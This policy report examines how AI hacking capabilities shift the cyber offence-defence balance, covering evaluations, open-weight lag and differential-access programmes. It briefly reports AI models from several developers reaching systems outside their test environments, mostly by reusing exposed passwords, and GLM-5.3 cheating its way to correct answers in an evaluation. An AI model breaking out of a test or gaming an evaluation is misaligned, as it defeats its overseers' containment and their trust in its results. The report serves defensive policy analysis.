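# Near-Term Policies to Steer Offensive AI Towards Defence and Global Security

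## What offensive AI is and what gives defenders an advantage

Offensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to attack, whether by breaking into computers, selecting military targets or helping to make a biological weapon. The same systems usually have peaceful or protective uses too, so a policy that only suppressed a capability would also take it from defenders. Many policies available to governments, AI developers and large institutions therefore try to change who benefits from a capability, and when. Whether they can succeed depends on what makes an attack cheaper or more expensive than the defence against it. Software security is the best field in which to study this, because researchers there can count flaws, fixes and costs.

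### One capability, two uses

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company's staff used it to search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. They placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and either found nothing or wrote a bug report that included a working demonstration. The staff ran hundreds of copies in parallel and assigned each a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw, starting with the files the model had ranked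 as most likely to contain one. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

Attackers and defenders can both use this procedure. It locates a flaw and often produces an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to attack. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out that defenders use an exploit mainly as evidence to show a maintainer (the person or team, often unpaid, that looks after a piece of open-source software) that a bug matters and which fix should come first. Criminals use it to break into systems. Training also improves defensive and offensive skills together. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for these skills in particular; Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

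Attackers have such tools too. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that Google had seen state-linked groups and criminal gangs adopt systems in which several AI agents work together on an intrusion.

### The life of a flaw

A coding mistake can create a flaw that goes unnoticed for decades. In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, added a feature that lets two computers agree more precisely on which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The new code checked the end of a range of numbers sent by the other computer, but not the start. The missing check, combined with a second mistake and an arithmetic overflow, let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. Mythos Preview found the flaw 27 years later, during a campaign of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 and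 produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly discount that figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Some coding mistakes become dangerous only when the software later changes. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the same team traced a flaw to code from 2003 that did no harm until a rewrite in 2010 made it reachable.

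Finding a possible vulnerability is only the first step towards a working exploit. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report, which is a suspicion, from a vulnerability that the maintainer has accepted as genuine, and both from an exploit chain that works reliably against a well-protected target. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, far more than anyone would pay for a suspicion. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers use before the maker has published a fix. Google counted 90 of them in use during 2025.

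Someone who finds a vulnerability and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software maker privately and publishing the details only after a set time or a fix. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus 45. The maker checks the report, writes a patch (a software change that removes the vulnerability) and releases it, often with a CVE, an entry in the international public list of known vulnerabilities. The patch protects users only once they install it, and its release lets anyone compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Chauvin notes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that users who delay become acutely exposed once the patch is out, and AI shortens the time they have. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has uncovered an AI framework designed to compare the old and new code and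 write the exploit.

An attacker can therefore exploit a flaw before any defender has found it, while the maker is still working on a patch, or after the patch is released but before users install it. When Anthropic published its account in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

Attackers also have ways into a computer that don't depend on flaws in code, so many break-ins would still happen even if code were flawless. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 count, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, through stolen or abused credentials in 22% and through phishing in 16%.

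### Why more searching helps attackers first and defenders later

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The term comes from military and strategic studies (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). If a state needs $3 million of forces to overcome a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Nobody can confidently state such a ratio for software. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn also doubts that a single balance is worth defining, since money spent, damage done and coercive power can all change in different ways.

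It is easier to assess which way the balance between offence and defence is shifting. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noticed that the usual definition assumes the balance is the same at every level of investment, so if $3 million beats $1 million, then $300 million should beat $100 million. They found that for software flaws, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

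An example with 100 flaws illustrates their reasoning. Suppose attackers and defenders search separately, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. Attackers then find 100 × p flaws. Defenders miss a share 1 − p of those, which leaves attackers with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If the two sides differ in skill, the count is 100 × a × (1 − d), where a is the attackers' probability of finding a given flaw and d is the defenders'.

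| Attackers find each flaw with probability | Defenders find each flaw with probability | Usable flaws attackers hold | Flaws an attacker must find, on average, to get one usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly all they find. The overlap grows as both search more, and when attackers find 90 flaws, defenders have already found 81 of them. If the two sides are equally skilled, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks when each side finds half of the total. The last column shows the attacker's effort per usable flaw, which barely rises while defenders are weak and then climbs steeply.

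In this arithmetic, a head start helps defenders, but its value depends mainly on how they use it. With both sides at 0.3, attackers hold 21 usable flaws. If only the defenders rise to 0.8, the number drops to 6. If the attackers then reach 0.8 too, the number rises to 16 if the defenders have not improved further, but falls to 4 if they have reached 0.95.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the mechanism to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because attackers can walk around the end. But the result does not hold for every kind of conflict. In their model of missile defence, if each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten, one missile gets through on average when 10 missiles face 10 interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100. Unless the defender can deploy enough interceptors to saturate the sky, more investment on both sides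 leads to more hits.

Whether software has passed the turn is a matter of judgement. Chauvin describes the past as sparse sampling, because skilled people were so scarce that neither side covered much code, and thinks AI is making dense coverage possible for the first time. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. That would put the reviewed code well past the turn, but the figure is one person's estimate and excludes code that nobody has reviewed.

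### Where the 100-flaw model breaks

Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their model assumes no new flaws appear during the contest, the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it, which amounts to assuming instant patching. They report that the basic pattern still holds when effort has diminishing returns. The other assumptions matter more for policy.

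Instant patching is the least realistic of these assumptions. In the case with attackers at 0.3 and defenders at 0.8, attackers hold 6 usable flaws. Suppose makers publish patches for all 80 flaws that defenders found, but a hospital installs only half of them. The hospital is then exposed to the 6 flaws and to 40 more that any attacker can locate from the patches, so most of its danger comes from flaws that defenders found.

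So far attackers have left most known flaws alone. Chauvin counts about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025, compared with roughly 240 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of flaws that attackers actually use. If most critical flaws are exploitable, as Chauvin assumes, then attackers' limited time has been protecting people, and AI agents remove that limit.

The assumption of a fixed pool of flaws is also wrong, since programmers and AI systems write new code every day. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models an organisation whose stock of hidden flaws keeps refilling and whose staff can fix only so many a month. The condition for safety is that, in the long run, valid reports arrive more slowly than staff can deal with them. An organisation that receives 15 reports a month and can fix 20 flaws is stable. If AI triples discovery to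 45, the backlog grows by 25 every month, and in Faghani's model an overloaded team also gets worse at picking out the dangerous flaws. Better discovery can therefore make an organisation less safe for a while, even if only defenders are finding the flaws.

Faster patching alone does not guarantee defenders an advantage either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the same race, in which security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its worked example, AI speeds up everything, including patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded. Neither model is based on measurements from real organisations, so both are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how likely it is.

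Another dispute is whether anyone can find and fix all the flaws in software. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, observes that attackers can never use a patched flaw again, which is why searching for flaws benefits defenders over time. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, argues that complex software, as currently written, contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws, so stronger tools will keep finding more. Chauvin responds that severe flaws tend to be shallow, meaning they are easy to see for anyone who happens to read the right lines of code. If Chauvin is right, each new generation of models will find fewer old flaws than the last, which maintainers can check.

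The independence assumption errs in the other direction. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defenders. If the results were identical, attackers would have no flaws that defenders had missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which gives some idea of the real overlap, tested ten models on 95 known flaws that AI systems had originally discovered. On average, one pass of a model found 68% of what four passes of the same model found, so a defender who scans once would miss about a third of what an attacker could find by scanning four times. Using different models helped a little. One pass each from the four leading models found 68 flaws, against 65 for four passes of the best one. The overlap between the two sides is therefore substantial, but defenders have to scan repeatedly to benefit from it.

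### Advantages that defenders can use, and what could cancel them

Counting flaws leaves out most of what happens during an intrusion. Lohn's survey of the literature lists nine standing advantages for defenders and nine for attackers. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can make an intruder get through every layer of defence. Attackers choose the target and the moment, need only one success, and can tolerate errors.

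Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University), then considers which of these factors AI would strengthen. Defenders stand to gain most from using AI for tedious work they currently fail to finish: cleaning up old code, applying security standards, installing updates, and mapping what is on the network. Defenders can also build systems that slow suspicious connections or require a human to confirm before important files are deleted or encrypted. These delays remove much of the value of an attacker's speed, with little inconvenience to legitimate users. A defender can also run a large AI model on its own servers, whereas an intruder may have to use a small one or limit the data it exchanges with the outside to avoid detection.

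Lohn's two conditions are that defenders keep up with the pace of discovery and that their AI tools are reliable, because a bad patch can do the very damage it was meant to prevent. The second condition has some experimental support. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers gained entry in 28.3% of cases. Once the defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium. With only 23 contests, it is safer to conclude that the defenders' lead shrank by a still unknown amount when the task became realistic.

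Lohn expects AI to help attackers in other areas by letting less skilled people carry out attacks, removing some of the clues that identify attackers, and letting aggressors prepare operations quickly enough to use them in a crisis.

Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds the worry that the cost of running AI could favour attackers. Older security software cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could use it everywhere. The strongest AI models cost money each time they run, and they do better the longer they run. A defender therefore has to pay to check all its systems, while an attacker pays to check only the ones it targets. If each search cost as much as the OpenBSD one, up to $20,000, an organisation that relies on 500 programs of that size would need up to $10 million to search them all as thoroughly, while an attacker could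 search just one.

Withers's report also judges that, for now, AI tends to favour defenders on the margin. It spends more space on the opposite case because the consequences would be worse, not because the evidence is stronger. Prices for a given level of capability have also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes of three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, though AI was already known to be able to find these flaws. Defenders can also share costs, which rival attackers mostly cannot do. One search of OpenBSD, for example, protects everyone who installs the resulting patches. Withers's argument that AI could favour attackers is therefore strongest for software and network set-ups that belong to a single organisation, which has nobody to share the costs with.

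### Where policy can act

Most deliberate attempts to shift this balance draw on two ideas. Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, rather than speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. Defensive acceleration, a term that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, popularised in 2023, emphasises building defences faster. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) applies this thinking to software by recommending research funding to "differentially promote cyber defense".

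A model that finds flaws belongs on both lists, so it fits neither idea neatly. Other tools more clearly favour defenders. Lohn recommends funding three that attackers have little use for: software that its makers can mathematically prove secure, ways to patch a system without shutting it down, and AI that does routine work without mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats the balance as depending partly on choices, including those about model access, research funding and deployment standards. Policymakers can intervene in four places.

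- Who gets a capability, and in what order. Differential access means giving chosen defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than potential attackers get, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing. In the 100-flaw example it raises d while a stays low.
- How fast the capability spreads after that. Theft, imitation and the publication of a model's parameters all raise a, and so set how long a head start lasts.
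- How fast targets become harder to attack. This covers finding flaws, fixing them and getting the fixes installed, along with the layers and delays that limit an intruder who gets in anyway.
- How states use the capability themselves. A government that discovers a flaw and keeps it for its own operations leaves every other user of that software exposed to whoever finds it next. Withers also warns that AI could cut the months of preparation that a major cyberattack now takes, which would make such attacks more useful in support of an invasion.

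## Measuring who is ahead before choosing a policy

A government that wants to give defenders a head start needs to know how well the newest models attack, how soon attackers will have comparable ones, and whether attacks are already rising. By December 2026 the British and American governments were testing models' hacking skills often and in some detail. They knew much less about what attackers were doing with those skills, and hardly anyone was measuring defence.

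### What the hacking tests measure

Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies. AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must chain many steps into one attack. No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag exercise before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

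The range in that evaluation, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

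Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that finishes three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This makes it hard to know how much to conclude from the May retest. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The same version was the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

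AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault.

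The models began with a connection to the network and no login details. They worked out how the protected services behaved, ran experiments on them and built their own tools. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Zorz also lists what made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked recent patches. The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a stage the range should have tested. However, AISI thinks bigger budgets, better tooling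 or a human guide could all improve the models' results.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In KBY Technologies' account, the agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone is monitoring the network and can respond in time. The NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

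### Reading a benchmark score

A benchmark score is easy to misread without knowing how it is calculated. ExploitBench, which both institutes have used, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the model receives a description of each flaw and tries to climb a ladder of 16 capabilities, ending with the ability to run any code it likes. The score is the average share of the ladder climbed. A model can therefore score 50% without building working exploits for half the flaws, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it could have found them.

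In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In August, another Chinese company, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), launched GLM-5.3 with a reported ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Small differences between separately announced scores deserve little weight, because testers can allow different budgets and amounts of prompting.

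ChinaTechNews led with another benchmark, CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the two models, because Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as errors in the test allow.

Longer tasks separate the models better. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model got some of its correct answers in Irregular's evaluation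 by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached an answer before they count it.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on that skill, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is much less certain. Newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

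If older models that anyone can use already find most of the flaws, a government that restricts the newest model mainly keeps attackers from getting working exploits. The restriction does less to keep the flaws themselves secret.

These scores don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because they cover only one side. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, just one is explicitly about defence. In it, models read reports about attackers and write rules to detect them. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive work, or to track how that changes.

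### How long a lead lasts

The lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an equally capable one that attackers can use freely. In practice researchers measure it with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. (Whether developers should publish such models is a separate argument.)

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag at four to seven months in July 2026, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. That matches the low end of AISI's range.

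Estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree more. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, launched in August, is level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed as a product. Both findings can be right, because Barry uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and a model can catch up at building exploits while trailing on long attacks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to prefer the government institutes' figures where they exist.

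The most recent figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which found the two models about equally capable. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi finished the attack on a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Kimi is better, or to rule out that it is noticeably worse. Neither model solved Zero Energy.

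| Measured by | Follower | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Leading open-weight models | Earlier closed models | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Earlier closed models | 4–7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

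Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure. If we count from November 2026, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

The followers' lag, measured in months, can shrink while the gap in skill stays the same or grows. AISI tracks how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. At the slower pace, a lag of six to ten months means that the leaders can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the followers can. At the faster pace, a lag of four to seven months means 1.8 to 2.8 times as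 long. Defenders have less time than before, but attackers who rely on free models are still about as far behind in ability, or further.

The lag also applies only to attackers who wait for open models. A government with its own models, or a criminal who gets around the safeguards on a closed one, doesn't have to wait for the open version. Researchers also usually count the lag from a model's release, which leaves out the time the developer had it privately, when its staff could already have been looking for flaws.

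### What attackers have done so far

If AI were already giving attackers a large advantage, one might expect more successful attacks, but as of autumn 2026 nobody had clearly shown such a rise. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable increase in attacks. In November, the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had just patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

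The security writer Adrian Sanabria explains this in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), arguing that opportunistic attackers have no reason to pay for new flaws because they can still make money from ones that are years old. He had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. The NCSC's annual report supports part of this account, since even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. Sanabria also complained that hacking benchmarks leave out cost, and guessed that even a five-figure bill might deter attackers. AISI's later figures of $168 and $42 weaken that objection considerably, although they cover only successful runs on simulated networks and not the work of choosing a victim, staying hidden or collecting a ransom.

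Statistics about attacks can also mislead. Google's count of 90 zero-days in 2025 includes only those that someone detected, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new. The time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation is even harder to interpret. Suppose that attackers always exploit half of the flaws they use two days after publication and the other half after two years. In December 2026, the average would be about a year for flaws published in 2022 but two days for flaws published in 2026, because the slower half of the 2026 exploits would not have happened yet. The apparent drop would be due entirely to the date of the count. Before relying on such a figure, a policymaker should ask which flaws it includes, what date it measures from, how it treats zero-days and whether flaws from every year were tracked for equally long.

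Attributing an attack to AI is harder than counting it. Some of the clearest cases of models breaking into real systems came from security evaluations in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the test. Martin notes that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Google has also reported AI-assisted intrusions, but some other claims come from the victims themselves. On 4 December The Record, the news site for which Martin writes, reported that the American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for a ten-day website outage. Victims usually see the intrusion but not the tool used. The company that runs a closed model can search its own records for misuse, but nobody holds such records for a model that attackers run on their own computers. Attribution is likely to get harder as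 attackers move to open-weight models.

For the same reason, the absence of reported attacks using a particular model proves little. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees a weaker case for banning open models because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its parameters came out. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attack using GLM-5.3 might look like any other.

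The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term because AI easily compresses their work, such as finding a flaw and building an exploit, into fewer steps and less time. AI does not as readily speed up the work of defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted by Martin, adds that an attacking system gets a clear signal when it succeeds. Defence often has no such signal, and a person has to weigh each action because a bad fix can do damage.

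The NCSC's own annual report says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems. This conflicts with Chismon's view less than it seems to, because Chismon is describing how freely each side can use AI agents today, while the report makes the defenders' advantage conditional on investment and disciplined adoption. The National Academies likewise think AI could favour defenders in the long run.

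The flat attack figures also don't refute the National Academies' judgement, which is a forecast based on how the work is done. If Sanabria is right, attackers are holding back because old flaws still suffice, and will do so only while those flaws remain. That is a good reason to fix old systems now, but it also means that 2027 may not look like 2026.

### Calculating the defenders' head start

The lag is useful to defenders only if they can finish their work within it. A simple subtraction shows whether they can:

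head start = lag − (days to find a flaw + days to fix it + days to install the patch)

Suppose that defenders get a new model on the day of its release and attackers get an equivalent one 120 days later. If defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, the software's maker needs 90 to fix it, and users need 30 to install the patch, then the patch is in place after 150 days, 30 days after attackers get their model. If the maker fixed the flaw in 30 days, the patch would be in place 30 days before. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, though the lags of 120 and 210 days roughly match the ends of AISI's range.

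| Lag | Find | Fix | Install | Result for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 days late |
| 120 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 days early |
| 210 days | 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 days early |
| 120 days | 30 | 90 | 1 | 1 day late |
| 120 days | 30 | 30 | 120 | 60 days late |

With a 90-day fix, the policy fails by a month at the short end of AISI's range and succeeds by two months at the long end. A policymaker who doesn't know the lag more precisely should plan for the short end. The fourth row assumes that users install patches within a day, close to the NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Even patching that quickly barely makes up for a slow fix, which is one argument for shorter disclosure deadlines. The last row could be a hospital that takes four months to install any patch. The policy that puts other users a month ahead leaves the hospital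 two months behind, so an average head start can hide the organisations in most danger.

The subtraction favours defenders in two ways. It assumes they all start on the first day, but an organisation that waits 45 days for access loses 45 days of its head start. It also assumes attackers can do nothing until they have an equivalent model, but some will find the flaw with older tools, and others will work from the patch once it is out. In the second row, users are exposed to attackers working from the patch from day 60, when the maker publishes it, to day 90, when users finish installing it, even though the equivalent model is still at least a month away.

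## Choosing which defenders get new capabilities first

In 2026, AI developers mostly decided for themselves which defenders got new models early. Giving defenders this head start, known as differential access, went from a policy proposal to common practice within months. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it, and Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, as Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

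### Rating the capability, then the defender

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out a procedure for developers to follow. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives a short version.

The developer starts by rating how well the model can hack. This rating stands in for risk, because predicting how much harm a model will do once many people use it is much harder. IAPS suggests a scale like AISI's, which runs from no skill at level 0 to the skill of a well-resourced state at level 6. A model that reaches level 2 at one kind of task and level 5 at another counts as a 5. The developer should also account for what users can add, since better tools can let a model carry out attacks it couldn't manage alone.

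Next the developer decides what early access is for, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and rates possible defenders by importance and competence. Importance means how much damage attackers could do by breaking into them, or how many others their work protects. Competence means whether they can use a powerful model well without losing control of it. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. A water utility is vital to the people it serves, but may employ nobody who can run the model safely. An independent researcher who runs no critical system may still be important because they can find flaws in software that millions of people use.

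The two ratings then guide a choice among three approaches.

| Approach | Suited to | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk skills, or skills that open models already have | Opens the model widely and helps defenders adopt it | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk skills | Sets up tiers with identity checks and monitoring | Vetting is slow and can favour well-resourced applicants |
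| Deny by Default | Skills comparable to a state's | Admits a few defenders, or runs the model on their behalf | Most defenders go without |

Even Deny by Default is meant to benefit defenders. The model's owner could keep the model in-house, use it to attack clients' networks with their permission, and give them the results. A water utility, for example, could then learn its weaknesses without running the model itself.

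The procedure leaves a lot to judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about similar risks, but Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations while OpenAI tried to reach as many verified defenders as it could (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

### Project Glasswing: a short list of important organisations

Anthropic's first design was close to Deny by Default. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve launch partners, including itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the other eleven were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and networking companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical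 software also received Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it didn't explain how it made the estimate. Each new member also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. In IAPS's terms, Anthropic selected for importance and set a minimum for competence. Neither announcement describes how Anthropic monitored members' use of the model.

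Anthropic presented the short list as temporary. It said it could not release the model generally until it had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse, and it knew of no developer that had built them. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were well under 1% of those who would need access.

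### Trusted Access for Cyber: an application open to more people

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals and organisations can apply, and may have to describe their security work and the account they will use for it. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model.

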